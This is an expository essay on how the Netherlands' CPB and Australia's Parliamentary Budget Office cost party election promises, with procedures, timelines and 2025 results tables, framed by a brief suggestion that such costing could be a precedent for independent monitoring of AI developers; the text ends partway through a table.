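# Election manifesto costing in the Netherlands and Australia, and what it suggests for independent monitoring of AI developers

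## What manifesto costing is and who does it

In manifesto costing, an independent body calculates how a party's election plans would affect the public budget and, in some systems, the economy. In the Netherlands, a state economics bureau, the CPB, has done this since 1986. In Australia, the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) costs promises for members of the federal parliament, and after each election it must also publish its own costing of what the main parties promised. Dutch parties submit their plans by choice, and for some years nearly all of them did, so costing is a possible precedent for how the companies that build the most capable AI models could come to accept independent monitoring.

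Britain has neither the Dutch nor the Australian system, and its 2024 general election shows what costing is for. The Conservative Party promised tax cuts of £17 billion a year. Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a private research institute, expressed "a degree of scepticism" about how the party would fund them, as Public Finance reported in *IFS publishes manifesto verdicts* (2024). To judge the promise, a voter would have to know whether £17 billion was the right figure, which depends on how many people pay those taxes and how they would react to paying less. The voter would also have to know whether the government would fund the tax cuts by raising other taxes, cutting public services or relaxing its limit on borrowing. Johnson (2024), in *General election 2024 manifesto analysis*, warned that many services probably faced cuts anyway if debt was to stop rising.

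She would also have to know how taxes were going to change anyway. Paul Johnson, then the institute's director, complained that both main parties kept silent about a tax rise of £10 billion a year that they were committed to, as Full Fact reported in *IFS says party manifestos 'largely ignored' the raw facts* (2024). The rise came from freezing tax allowances and thresholds for three more years, so more of people's pay would become taxable as wages grew. A household that counted on the tax cuts without knowing about the freeze would have misjudged its tax bill.

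### The information problem

A determined voter could look up most of this, but hardly any voters will. Bos and Teulings (2011), in *Evaluating election platforms*, explain why with a standard argument from public economics. Gathering knowledge about policy takes effort, but once somebody has gathered it, everyone can use it. Each voter therefore does best to leave the work to others, and too little of it gets done. Electing representatives partly solves this, since they have the time to study policy. But they also want to win, and a party gains by adopting whatever view of the economy makes its plans look affordable. Voters know this and may distrust a party's figures even when they are right, so a party gets little credit for calculating them properly. Bos and Teulings propose financing an independent institution to do the analysis.

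Bos and Teulings add that politicians are tempted to promise money now to the groups whose votes they need and leave open who will pay for it later, as with an unfunded tax cut. Parties in government also have ministries to do calculations for them, while opposition parties, especially small ones, do not. Bos and Teulings claim that costing helps even out this difference.

In 1972, a Dutch economics journal asked the major parties about inflation, incomes, jobs, growth and planning. Three weeks before the election, it printed essays by seven of them, with an editorial that accused politicians of seducing voters with vague promises. But essays still let the parties be vague, and nobody ran calculations on their plans until 1986.

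Bos and Teulings both worked at the CPB, Teulings as its director, so they were defending their own institution's work. Their argument also has a gap, because a published costing still takes effort to read. They concede that the great majority of voters will not spend a minute on the CPB's report, and that it reaches the public through journalists and through politicians quoting it at each other. So costing removes the expense of producing the information, but most voters still rely on others to tell them what it says.

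### What a costing measures

Every costing compares a party's plans with a baseline, which is a projection of the budget and the economy under unchanged policy. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the latest edition of the comparison of party plans known in English as *Charted Choices*, puts baseline growth in Dutch public spending on health care at about €16 billion over the coming term of government, largely because the population is ageing. Under the plans of the VVD, a conservative-liberal party, spending would grow by €6.4 billion. The VVD could truthfully say that it was spending more on care, and an opponent could truthfully accuse it of cutting nearly €10 billion, so people need to know the baseline to see that both claims describe the same plan.

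The evaluator costs individual measures. A measure is one policy change that is concrete enough to put a figure on. "Affordable care" is too vague to count, but the amount that patients must pay themselves each year before their health insurance starts to pay is a measure. In the 2010 costing, that amount was €300 under the VVD's plans and zero under the Socialist Party's. The full list of measures that a party submits is its package. The CPB works from the package, which can differ a good deal from the manifesto the party gives voters.

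The direct budget cost of a measure is what it adds to or takes from the budget before the rest of the economy reacts. If a party lowers unemployment benefit, for example, the direct effect is a saving. But unemployed people then have less to spend, so shops sell less and the state collects less in consumption taxes, which reduces the saving. Over a longer period, the lower benefit may push more people into work, and the budget improves again. Bos and Teulings use this case to show how much the result depends on the year in which it is measured. At the end of a four-year term, the loss of consumer spending dominates, so an evaluator who looks no further will overrate parties that stimulate the economy and underrate parties that reform it.

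A direct costing can account for changes in people's behaviour, but it leaves out the feedback through growth, employment and prices. Bowen, the first head of the PBO, says that each of its costing documents sets out assumptions about how people would respond, and the CPB's direct estimates can allow for tax evasion. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2026) defines a costing purely as the financial impact of a proposed policy change on the federal budget, while the CPB also estimates the effects on employment, household purchasing power and poverty, among other things.

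Those wider effects matter to many voters, but they are also much easier to dispute. Bos and Teulings explain this with an argument from the economist Thomas Piketty. People on the left tend to attribute income to social background and people on the right to effort. Each group acts on its belief, and this produces data that fit both beliefs. If that is correct, a party's flattering assumption may be sincere, and an evaluator who settles on one figure for how strongly people respond to taxes and benefits has taken a side in a political argument. Bos and Teulings call it remarkable that all Dutch parties had broadly come to accept the CPB's figures. A new evaluator elsewhere could not count on parties accepting its figures in the same way.

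### The Dutch bureau and the Australian office

The CPB and the PBO are independent fiscal institutions, also called fiscal councils. These are publicly funded, non-partisan bodies that analyse budgets and fiscal policy. Bowen counts about thirty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that have one. Most were set up after the 2008 financial crisis, and very few of them cost manifestos.

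The CPB, the oldest of these bodies, started work in 1945 under Jan Tinbergen, a pioneer of statistical modelling who later shared the first Nobel Prize in economics. Its Dutch name, Centraal Planbureau, means "central planning bureau". *The world's oldest fiscal watchdog* (Bos and Teulings, 2012) calls the name a misnomer, because the bureau made forecasts and assessments from the start and never issued plans for anyone to follow. The government already based its 1946 budget on the bureau's estimates of the economy. From then on, the Ministry of Finance no longer had a say in the growth and unemployment forecasts behind its own budget, so it had less room to manipulate them.

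Unusually for a watchdog, the CPB is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012), a set of rules issued by the prime minister and printed in the government gazette, protects its independence. No minister may give the bureau instructions about its research methods or the content of its reports. The responsible minister still controls money and staff, and may within reason require the director to include particular work in the yearly programme. At least 80% of the bureau's work must run on regular government funding, and it may not take requests from commercial organisations. These rules rest on a cabinet decision. An act of 1947 mentions the CPB, but it mainly concerns the yearly economic plan and contains little about how the bureau operates, so a hostile cabinet could presumably weaken the protection without asking parliament.

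So far the bureau has been able to contradict the government it belongs to. In the mid-1990s, when ministers planned a freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany, the bureau calculated on its own initiative that the costs would greatly exceed the benefits. The government protested and built the line anyway. Bos and Teulings judge that the calculation was largely correct. They also argue that being part of government gives the bureau inside information and a place in daily policy-making, but makes its independence, real or perceived, harder to maintain.

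The PBO is a department of the parliament, outside the executive. It opened in 2012, after minor parties and independents had bargained for it in a parliament where no party held a majority. Any senator or member of the lower house may ask it for a costing. It has no minister and answers to the presiding officers of the two houses. The Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Parliamentary Budget Officer) Act 2011* bars them from directing its head's analytical work. Its independence therefore has a firmer legal footing than the CPB's, but that independence has drawbacks. Bowen wrote that the office had no statutory power to demand information and depended on agreements with government departments. Parkinson (2026), in *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office 2025-26*, found that members of parliament held the office in high esteem and that its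 mandate needed no change, but also that it had to compete for funds without a minister to speak for it, and that its service would decline unless its budget rose.

The Australian act also bars the PBO from preparing its own economic forecasts or budget estimates, a task that is central to the CPB's work. The PBO must build on the government's official figures instead. Before an election, its baseline is the outlook that the heads of the Treasury and the Department of Finance publish, while the CPB produces its own baseline. A Dutch party that thinks the forecast is too gloomy is therefore disputing the evaluator's own work, which is not the case in Australia.

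Neither body may recommend a policy. Bowen explains that the PBO gives no policy advice in order to preserve its non-partisan status. Its staff may only discuss with a member how different options would work out. According to JVI (2019), Sander van Veldhuizen of the CPB said in a lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre for officials, that the bureau will analyse any proposal and might even rank proposals by their effects, but will not express a preference. The CPB also insists that *Charted Choices* is not a voting guide.

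In practice, evaluation and advice can be hard to separate. Bos and Teulings themselves write of the CPB's "policy recommendation" in the 1970s that wages should grow more slowly, and of its "pleas" for this, which took effect in the early 1980s. The recommendation came with a new model in which high wages damaged the country's capacity to produce, and politicians who accept a model like that hardly need separate advice to restrain wages.

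### Two kinds of election

The same calculation serves different purposes in the two countries because their elections produce governments in different ways. Parties win the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house in proportion to their national vote, and none comes near a majority. According to Bos and Teulings, the three largest parties held 90% of the seats in 1968 but only 55% by 2011. After every election, several parties must therefore negotiate, often for months, a coalition agreement that governs policy for the rest of the term.

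A Dutch manifesto is an opening bid in coalition talks, so even voters whose party enters government cannot expect to get all of it. Costing helps the negotiators at least as much as the voters. Negotiators start with a common list of costed measures, and according to Bos and Teulings they freely take budget cuts from it that other parties thought of, including parties outside the talks. The bureau commonly costs the resulting coalition agreement as well. In February 2026, CPB and the state's environmental assessment agency, PBL, published *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, which showed that the newest agreement would spend more on defence and less on care and social security, and raise taxes on income and work.

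Australians elect their lower house from single-member districts, and in practice they choose between the Labor Party and the Coalition, a long-standing alliance of the Liberal and National parties. Usually one of the two wins a majority and governs alone. Smaller parties matter more in the Senate, where seats are roughly proportional within each state. Because the winner has no coalition partner to blame for a broken promise, an Australian list of commitments comes much closer to a programme for government, and the main question before polling day is whether the list adds up. The government has the Treasury to help it answer that question, but the opposition had very little such help before 2012.

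Britain has no public body that costs manifestos. The IFS has filled that gap at every general election since 1997, with money from charitable funders (in 2024, the Nuffield Foundation and the abrdn Financial Fairness Trust). It comments on the manifestos whether or not the parties want it to, so it can accuse them of a "conspiracy of silence", a phrase that neither the CPB nor the PBO would use. But it has to rely on what the parties choose to publish.

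## How the Dutch bureau turns a manifesto into costed measures

The CPB costs the package of measures a party submits, not its printed manifesto, so the calculation leaves out any promise missing from the package. The party submits its package in confidence and may change it as results come in. Voters see it only on the day the CPB publishes all the results. The October 2025 edition of *Charted Choices* devotes nearly half of its 308 pages to lists of the costed measures, which readers have to check to find out what the figures cover.

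### From invitation to publication

The Dutch government fell in July 2023, and an early election was held on 22 November. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), which reports the resulting costings, says that on 14 July the bureau invited only the parties that had won seats at the previous election to take part. Twenty-six parties were standing, and CPB's English press release, *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), explains that the bureau lacked the capacity to cost all their manifestos without losing quality. A new party must therefore win a seat in parliament before it can use a CPB costing to persuade voters that its plans add up.

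The CPB published the rules on 2 August in its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), which also pointed parties to ready-made options, such as a Finance Ministry list of possible budget cuts and tax changes with their effects on the budget. Parties had until 9 August to sign up. The CPB published the baseline on 17 August, and parties had to submit their packages by noon on 21 August. Some party congresses had yet to meet, so the CPB accepted that details would still change, but it needed the bulk of each package to start calculating.

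Over the next five weeks, the bureau and the parties worked out what each measure meant. Each party had one contact person at the CPB, who took its questions to the specialists and brought their questions back. On 26 September each party received the direct budget cost of its measures and had three days to revise the package. On 23 October it received the full results, including growth and purchasing power, and had two days to make final, marginal changes. On 3 November it got a draft of its own chapter to check for factual errors. The CPB published the costings of all eight parties together on 8 November, two weeks before the vote.

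The March 2021 parliamentary election was held on schedule, and CPB's *Routekaart Keuzes in Kaart* (2019) gives the planned dates for that election's costing round.

| Step | 2021 election | 2023 election |
|---|---|---|
| CPB publishes the rules | 25 September | 2 August |
| Parties sign up by | 6 November | 9 August |
| CPB publishes the baseline | 26 November | 17 August |
| Parties submit their packages | 30 November | 21 August |
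| Parties receive the direct budget cost | 7 January | 26 September |
| CPB publishes all results | 1 March | 8 November |
| Election day | 17 March | 22 November |

Most of the time lost in 2023 was taken from the parties' preparation. They had nineteen days between the rules and the deadline for packages, compared with more than nine weeks for the 2021 election. The CPB's own time, from the package deadline to publication, shrank only from thirteen weeks to eleven. To save work, the bureau dropped the long-term indicators, left out more of the small measures and refused to analyse far-reaching reforms that it had never costed before. Parties could have had such reforms analysed earlier, outside election season.

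The bureau can lose goodwill when it narrows its analysis. In 2010, after another government had fallen, the CPB still reported long-term effects but had no time to calculate how the packages would affect the economy during the coming term or the purchasing power of different groups of households. Most parties were unhappy about the omissions, and Bos and Teulings thought two of them might decline to take part if it happened again. They also report that politicians chose the 2010 election date to leave just enough time for a costing.

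### Why the exchange stays secret

Until publication, no party can see another's package, and the CPB will not say who is taking part. When it needs advice from the tax office or a ministry, it describes the measure without naming the party behind it. In 2023 it also borrowed staff from the Finance Ministry and two health bodies under confidentiality agreements. The CPB reserves the right to respond in public if a party leaks something about its own costing.

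The bureau keeps this process secret because parties find it hard to turn ambitions into policy. They test measures, see the results and revise them, which they would be unlikely to do in front of journalists. Secrecy presumably also stops parties from waiting for a rival's figures and then outbidding that rival. The drawback is that voters see only the corrected version, so nobody outside the party and the bureau will find out if a party's first package would have caused a large deficit.

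For the 2025 edition, the CPB kept both chances to revise but did more to make measures concrete. Parties still had to say what they wanted to achieve, and the bureau helped fill in the details. For some complex measures it had never costed, the CPB agreed on a simpler version with the party and costed that. It listed a few measures without a figure, only to record what the party intended. The bureau's help reduces the work for parties, especially those with few economists, but it also means that the CPB now helps draft some of the measures it evaluates.

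### The rules for a package

Parties have to submit specific measures. In 2025, for example, the joint list of GroenLinks and the Labour Party (GroenLinks-PvdA) submitted a 5.7% rise in the minimum wage, to €18.00 an hour in 2030, with all social benefits and the rent allowance rising along with it. The CPB estimated the extra spending at €5.3 billion. In the first decade of costing, the bureau published only an overview of the main cuts, tax changes and spending plans. Since 2002 it has also grouped the effects by area, such as defence or education, so readers can see which party would spend the most on each.

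The measure must also be one that central government can take. This rules out promises about European policy, which depend on other countries. Deals with hospitals, municipalities or employers are a harder case, because the government cannot be sure the other side will agree. The CPB counts a deal that costs money, since the state can always pay more. It counts a deal meant to save money only if the government could impose the saving itself if talks failed.

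The CPB leaves small measures out of the calculation. The threshold was €100 million in the 2021 round, and the CPB raised it to €200 million for 2023 to limit the work. It kept that threshold in 2025 but made an exception for binding rules on greenhouse gases and nitrogen, which may matter a great deal even if they cost the state nothing. In 2023 a party could combine small spending increases into a single item of €200 million. Otherwise, a €150 million promise is left out, even if the party campaigns heavily on it.

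The bureau also caps savings that a party does not spell out. In 2023 the CPB credited a party that promised a more efficient civil service with a cut of at most 0.5% a year, or €0.4 billion in 2028, because larger cuts had proved too ambitious in the past. The results would also not show any worsening of government services, so without a cap the saving would appear to have no downside. For subsidies the limit was €0.9 billion, because a party that proposes a general cut does not have to say who would lose their subsidy.

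Some of these limits come from experience. The bureau counts no savings from a freeze on civil servants' pay, because other payments to staff rose during the 2010 to 2014 freeze and offset the savings. A party can count revenue from extra tax inspectors only up to half of what they cost, so it can't fund its plans by promising to catch more fraud.

Since 2010 a party has had to accept the analysis of every topic or stay out. In 2002 three of the eight participating parties, which together held 71 of the 150 seats, declined the analysis of the environment and mobility. Bos and Teulings don't give a reason for the change, but it is probably that parties free to choose their topics will skip the ones on which they do badly, so voters can't compare them where they most need to.

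Finally, the CPB treats each party as if it governed alone and could carry out its whole package, though no Dutch party will ever be in that position. The CPB calls the exercise a "what-if" analysis and says it shows the direction a party wants to go. The bureau also gives every measure the same starting date and lets its effect grow in equal steps until the end of the term, so a party cannot make its plans look better by delaying a tax rise or bringing forward a tax cut.

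### From direct cost to long-run debt

The bureau first calculates a measure's direct budget cost, including the most immediate changes in behaviour. If a party raises the duty on petrol, for example, people will buy less of it, so the tax will bring in less than the new rate multiplied by current sales. For health care, the bureau uses a model estimated from the individual medical costs of everyone insured in the country. When the amount that patients must pay themselves goes up, part of the bill moves from the state to the patient, and some people also use less care. For many taxes, the bureau has no such data. It admits that a change in behaviour is often plausible but its size is unknown, and it uses rules of thumb instead.

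The bureau runs changes to income tax, benefits and allowances through a model called Mimosi, which applies them to a sample of 100,000 households. Mimosi calculates the cost to the state, the change in each household's purchasing power, and the number of people in poverty. Another model, Micsim, estimates how many days a week people would choose to work and use childcare under the new rules, based on how households reacted to such changes in the past.

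The CPB then feeds the whole package into Saffier, its model of the Dutch economy. If a party raises income tax on employees, for example, they demand higher wages to make up for it, so employers bear part of the tax. Higher wages affect prices and jobs, which in turn affect what the state collects in tax and pays in benefits. The CPB doesn't run Saffier on single measures, so it can state how much faster the economy would grow under a party's plans but not which measure is responsible.

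The 2025 edition projects government debt in 2060. This projection matters because the population is ageing, and a plan that is affordable in 2030 may not be when many more people need a pension and nursing care. The bureau runs many simulations and reports the middle result and the shares in which debt rises above 60% and above 100% of GDP. It also estimates how many hours people would work once they had fully adapted to the new policy, which for most measures takes less than ten years.

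The environmental results come from PBL, the environmental agency, which ran a separate analysis in 2023. Parties could choose whether to take part, and five of the eight did, so the problem that the all-or-nothing rule had solved returned for the environmental results. PBL's *Analyse leefomgevingseffecten verkiezingsprogramma's* (2023) was more qualitative than its 2021 analysis, which had concentrated on figures for 2030. PBL and the CPB also used different baselines. For example, a party that wanted to keep a certain farming and nature fund had to list this as a measure for PBL but not for the CPB. Each party was responsible for keeping its two packages consistent.

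In 2025 the CPB and PBL worked together, and all ten parties' plans were assessed on climate and nitrogen. PBL staff joined the talks with parties when the environment came up. PBL estimates how each measure would change greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 and ammonia emissions in 2035 (most ammonia emissions come from livestock farming). It then corrects for overlap between measures.

The CPB reports some results as numbers, some only as arrows and some only in text. Nine indicators have arrows, on a scale from two down to two up, with a flat arrow for little or no change from the baseline. For five of them, the report also gives the underlying figure: the budget balance, long-run debt, growth, purchasing power and hours worked. For climate, nitrogen, housing supply and the population's skills, it gives an arrow and an explanation but no figure. Poverty has a figure but no arrow. For business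 investment and the quality of health care, the bureau writes only a few paragraphs.

The cut-offs make the arrows rather coarse. A package that changes the budget balance by less than 0.3% of GDP gets a flat arrow, and one that changes it by 0.8% or more gets two arrows. To earn two arrows on climate, a party has to bring 2040 emissions at least 20 million tonnes below the baseline. A party just short of that threshold looks the same as one that barely earned its first arrow, and readers have no printed climate figure to tell them apart.

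### Two packages from 2025

The VVD and D66, a progressive liberal party, both took part in 2025, and their packages move the budget in opposite directions. The CPB's results for the two are below. "Revenue" means the change in taxes and compulsory contributions due to policy. The effect of a package is the party's total minus the baseline.

| | Baseline | VVD | D66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in spending, 2027–2030 (€ billion) | +30.4 | +20.6 | +49.4 |
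| Effect of the package on spending | | −9.8 | +19.0 |
| Change in revenue, 2027–2030 (€ billion) | +11.8 | +3.9 | +19.3 |
| Effect of the package on revenue | | −7.9 | +7.5 |
| Budget balance in 2030 (% of GDP) | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Economic growth (% a year) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Median purchasing power (% a year) | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| People in poverty in 2030 (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Government debt in 2060 (% of GDP) | 126 | 107 | 127 |

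Spending would rise under both parties, by €9.8 billion less than in the baseline under the VVD and by €19.0 billion more under D66. Both add €6.3 billion to defence, the amount the CPB calculated for a party that wants to meet the new NATO target in equal steps by 2035. Both also slow the growth of health care spending, the VVD by €9.7 billion and D66 by €7.4 billion. The VVD saves about €4 billion each on social security and on international cooperation. D66 puts about €5 billion each into education and into climate and the environment, and over €4 billion into transport.

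The VVD would raise €7.9 billion less revenue than in the baseline. It would cut spending by slightly more than that, so before the economy reacts the balance improves by just under €2 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. D66 would raise €7.5 billion more than in the baseline, which leaves €11.5 billion of its extra spending uncovered, or 0.8% of GDP according to the CPB. D66's revenue total includes almost €24 billion less in taxes on income and work than in the baseline, and almost €21 billion more in taxes on wealth and profits.

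The bureau then adds the feedback from each party's plans through the economy. D66's extra spending raises growth from 1.3% to 1.6% a year, and the additional tax revenue recovers 0.5% of GDP. The deficit in 2030 would be 2.8%, only 0.3 points worse than in the baseline. For the VVD, the feedback slightly worsens the balance, and the deficit would be 2.4%. On direct costs alone, the gap between the two parties would be 0.9 points. The model's assumptions about how the economy reacts to government spending reduce it to 0.4.

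By 2060 the gap is wide again: debt would reach 107% of GDP under the VVD's plans, compared with 126% in the baseline and 127% under D66's. Savings on care and pensions start small and grow as the population ages. The VVD would also raise the pension age and let benefits rise with prices instead of wages. The 2023 edition had no such projection, so its readers could not have seen a difference like this between two parties.

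The results for households show why the CPB reports several indicators side by side. Under the VVD's package, the purchasing power of the typical household grows a little faster than in the baseline, but the share of people in poverty rises to 3.5%. The VVD was the only one of the ten parties whose package would leave poverty higher in 2030 than in 2026. Both the purchasing power and poverty figures are correct, but a voter who saw only one of them would get a misleading picture of the package.

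### Why the results are not forecasts

The table does not show what the Netherlands would look like in 2030 if either party won. The CPB assumes that a party governs alone and that it can introduce every measure within the four-year term. The CPB calls the second assumption unrealistic. The tax office and the agencies that pay benefits would need many years to adapt their systems to some of the plans, and carrying out a whole package within one term would be difficult and sometimes impossible. The bureau includes such measures anyway to make the parties' intentions visible and comparable, and for that reason it warns against reading the results as forecasts.

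The test was somewhat stricter in 2023 than in 2025, when the CPB mainly checked whether a measure was possible in principle, however long it might take. In 2023 it left out measures that were impossible within the coming term for legal or practical reasons, and gave complex infrastructure works as an example. It also judged whether the government could spend all the money a party promised. The plans of GroenLinks-PvdA required so many new workers that the bureau doubted there were enough, and it assumed that €1.1 billion for government and health care would go unspent.

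The difference is one of degree, though. Even in 2023 the CPB usually gave parties the benefit of the doubt. For example, it costed a per-kilometre driving charge although it was very unsure that the government could introduce one in time. It explained that a tough test would give its own opinion too much influence over what parties could propose, which is a serious concern for an unelected body. But a lenient test lets a party balance its books with money that would arrive years late.

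The CPB argues that the value of the exercise lies in comparing parties, since an error in the baseline affects all of them alike. This is convincing for parties that propose ordinary changes to taxes and spending, but less so for Volt, a pro-European party that wanted to scrap all employers' social contributions and nearly all tax credits and allowances. The CPB projects that wages would rise by 5.5% a year under that package, against 3.3% in the baseline. It warns that its models rest on past data and suit limited changes to current policy. The figures for Volt are therefore much less reliable than those for the VVD or D66, although the same table gives them to the same number of decimals.

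When the bureau costs a coalition agreement, unlike a manifesto, it tries to allow for the time each measure needs and the problems agencies will face in carrying it out. A measure can therefore bring in less once a party is in government than it did in the party's package.

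## How Australia combines private costings with a compulsory report

A Dutch party decides once whether to take part, and if it does, the CPB publishes all its results before the vote. In Australia, members of parliament decide policy by policy whether to request a costing from the PBO, and they can keep both the request and the result private. After the election, however, the PBO must cost everything of substance that the major parties promised in public. A major party therefore can't avoid a costing, but voters don't see the official totals until weeks after the election.

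### How the office came about

The Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 lets parties ask the heads of the Treasury and the Department of Finance to cost their promises during an election campaign. Before the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) existed, an opposition that wanted an official costing had to give its plans to officials who worked for its opponents. In 2010 the Treasury and the opposition disagreed by billions of dollars about the cost of the opposition's promises, and the election gave neither side a majority. The members of parliament who agreed to keep Julia Gillard's Labor government in office made a parliamentary budget office one of their conditions.

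The idea was much older. Parkinson cites a Senate speech from 1982 and quotes Gillard calling in 2005 for all members to have "fair access to budget and economic projections". Malcolm Turnbull, a future Liberal prime minister, complained in 2011 that the opposition had "very little in the way of resources". Both were in opposition when they spoke. A government gains little from giving its rivals the help it already gets from the Treasury, which is probably why nothing happened until a government needed outside votes to survive. Parliament passed the law in 2011, with A$24.9 million for the first four years. In 2013 it added the duty to report after each election.

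### Costings that a member can keep secret

For most of the parliamentary term, a member can mark a request to the PBO as confidential. The office must then keep the request and its answer secret unless the member chooses to share them. Much of the data comes from government departments, which have up to ten days to supply it. Their officials may not discuss the PBO's requests with ministers' offices, and the PBO is exempt from freedom of information requests. Without these protections, an opposition that asked for a costing would risk revealing its plans to the government.

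The member has to spell out the policy, including who would be eligible, what the new rates would be and when the change would start. PBO staff will ask about anything unclear, but they are not allowed to suggest a better design. Members work around this limit by sending several versions of a policy and comparing the results. Between the 2022 and 2025 elections, the office received almost 3,000 requests containing 6,100 different options and completed 5,713 of the options.

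The service can be slow. In 2024–25 the median option took 22 working days, or 15 excluding time when requests were on hold, which the PBO leaves out of its performance figures. Some members told Parkinson that the office was a "black box", because they couldn't tell when an answer would come or what assumptions it was based on.

If a policy turns out to be too expensive, the member can drop it and nobody will know. An Australian party, unlike a Dutch one, can also publish the costings that suit it and withhold the rest, at least until after the election.

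A party's rivals can't get the missing figures either. The PBO will not cost a party's policy without that party's knowledge and participation, because doing so could look partisan. A member who wants a rival's idea costed has to present it as their own and supply the details. If they can't, the PBO moves the request down the queue. This keeps the office out of campaign attacks, but it also lets a party go through a whole campaign without an official figure for a promise it would rather not discuss.

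### Public requests that nobody makes

The rules change during the caretaker period, which runs from the dissolution of the lower house before an election until the result is clear or a new government takes office. In this period, the PBO must publish every new costing request it receives, and its answer as soon as it is ready. Only an authorised member of a parliamentary party or an independent member may request a costing, and only for a policy they have already announced. The Parliament of Australia's 2011 act defines an independent member as someone who held a seat immediately before the caretaker period. A first-time candidate therefore can't request a costing, just as a new Dutch party can't get one from the CPB.

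Nobody made a public request in either 2022 or 2025, most likely because parties didn't need to. The Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) explains in *Report requirements and methodology* (2025) that if a party sends a request before the caretaker period begins, the PBO continues to process it in confidence until polling day. A party that plans ahead can therefore get its costings privately during the campaign, and it gains little from a procedure that would publish bad results along with good ones. Parties can also ask the Treasury or the Department of Finance to cost a policy, but not one they have sent to the PBO.

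The contrast between thousands of private requests and no public ones suggests that politicians value the PBO's help much more when they control who sees the result. The comparison is a little unfair, since the private requests build up over three years and many concern early drafts.

| | Confidential costing | Public costing | Election Commitments Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any senator or member | A party's authorised member, or a sitting independent | The PBO, by law |
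| When | Outside the caretaker period | During the caretaker period | After the election |
| What it covers | Any policy the member specifies | Policies already announced | All announced promises that affect the budget |
| Who sees the result | The member, who may publish it | Everyone | Everyone |

### A report that parties cannot refuse

The Election Commitments Report is compulsory for every party that had at least five members of parliament when the campaign began. In 2025 these were Labor, the Greens and the Coalition, which counts as one party for this purpose. Each had to give the PBO a list of its publicly announced policies by 5pm on 2 May, the day before the election. The PBO published the lists unaltered on 4 May.

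If a party does not submit a list of its election commitments, the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) publishes a statement saying so, according to *2025 PBO Election commitments report key dates* (2025). The guidance mentions no other penalty. All three major parties submitted lists in 2025. They had also done so in 2013, the first election at which lists were required, according to the PBO's *Parliamentary party lists of election commitments* (2013).

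A party that withheld its list of promises would still be costed, because the PBO keeps its own list. During the campaign, PBO staff and colleagues on loan from government departments record what the parties promise. They read everything on party websites and in the parties' published budget plans, and closely follow the speeches and press releases of ministers and their opposition counterparts. They check the larger newspapers and news sites regularly, and social media when they have time. They don't look for leaflets in letterboxes, so they could miss a promise a candidate made only to local voters.

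The report includes a promise only if a candidate or member of the party made it in public, it is specific enough to cost, and it affects the federal budget. For example, both Labor and the Coalition talked about a possible Australian takeover of the port of Darwin. The PBO noted that this could be expensive but left it out because neither had made a final decision.

Where an announcement lacks detail, the PBO may fill the gap from the party's earlier confidential requests. It prints those details under a separate heading, so readers can see which parts of the policy the party had not made public. A party that announces a vague version of a policy therefore risks having the PBO publish the full version later. Where the PBO does not draw on earlier requests, it makes standard assumptions, such as that a policy will start on the 1 July after the election and continue indefinitely.

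Within three days of the end of the caretaker period, the PBO sends each major party the list it has compiled of that party's promises and explains any differences from the party's own list. The party has three days to comment. At least 48 hours before publication, the PBO also sends the party its part of the report in confidence, and the party can comment again. The PBO may revise its work in response but doesn't have to.

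In 2025 the Coalition used this right to object to the costing of its plan to shrink the public service. The official budget figures, which the PBO uses as its baseline, didn't include the future number of public servants. The office inferred from the projected wage bill and other data that this number would fall by 22,500 anyway, which reduced the savings the Coalition could claim. The Coalition called this baseline "fictitious" and pointed out that ministers had rejected such cuts. The PBO published the objection alongside the report. Although the office relied on official figures, it was still drawn into a dispute about the baseline because those figures were incomplete.

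Smaller parties and sitting independents can opt in to the report by telling the PBO two weeks before polling day. Unlike major parties, they can withdraw until 5pm on the day before the vote. Helen Haines, the independent member for Indi, in rural Victoria, took part in 2022 and 2025. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2025) also published a list from the independent member for Kooyong, in Melbourne, on its election page, though Haines is the only independent in the final report. The same page says that Senator Gerard Rennick opted in but didn't provide a list. Being named this way is presumably more embarrassing for a small party than never having volunteered.

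The PBO originally had 30 days after the caretaker period to publish the report. The *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Post-election Report) Act 2019* extended the deadline to seven days before the new parliament first sits, if that is later. The first report, in 2013, took 30 days, the 2022 report took 53 and the 2025 report took 48.

### What the 2025 report found

In 2022 the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) identified almost 2,000 promises and included 314 in its report. The PBO's *2025 Election Commitments Report* (2025) includes 637: 345 from the Greens, 214 from the Coalition, 63 from Labor and 15 from Haines. According to the main volume, staff assessed over 2,000 relevant announcements, while the appendix on methods gives the number of potential promises as over 3,000. By either count, most of what politicians announced was too vague, too small or too repetitive to include, or was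 already in the budget.

The number of promises is a poor measure of a party's ambition, because parties can group many small items into one. It also understates the programme of the party in power, which often puts much of it into a budget update just before calling the election. Those policies belong to the baseline and don't count as promises. In all five reports so far, the governing party had fewer promises than either of the other two major parties.

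The lists the parties submitted were fairly complete. The Coalition listed 208 promises. The PBO removed ten, mostly because they were parts of other promises or already in the baseline, and added sixteen it had found itself, which together worsened the budget by only A$0.1 billion over four years. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Australian Labor Party* chapter reports that Labor listed 74 promises, and that the PBO removed eleven that were already in the baseline and found none to add. Perhaps the parties had little to hide, or perhaps they were thorough because they knew the PBO was keeping its own record. The PBO also sent them its provisional lists every week during the campaign.

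The table below gives the combined effect of each party's promises compared with the baseline, in billions of Australian dollars. For the two cash balances, a plus sign means a smaller deficit.

| | Labor | Coalition | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying cash balance, four years to 2028–29 | +1.0 | +6.6 | −5.2 |
| Headline cash balance, four years to 2028–29 | −1.8 | +24.9 | −189.3 |
| Underlying cash balance, eleven years to 2035–36 | Slight improvement | −135.6 | −343.1 |
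| Gross government debt in 2035–36 | Little change | +147.3 | +703.0 |

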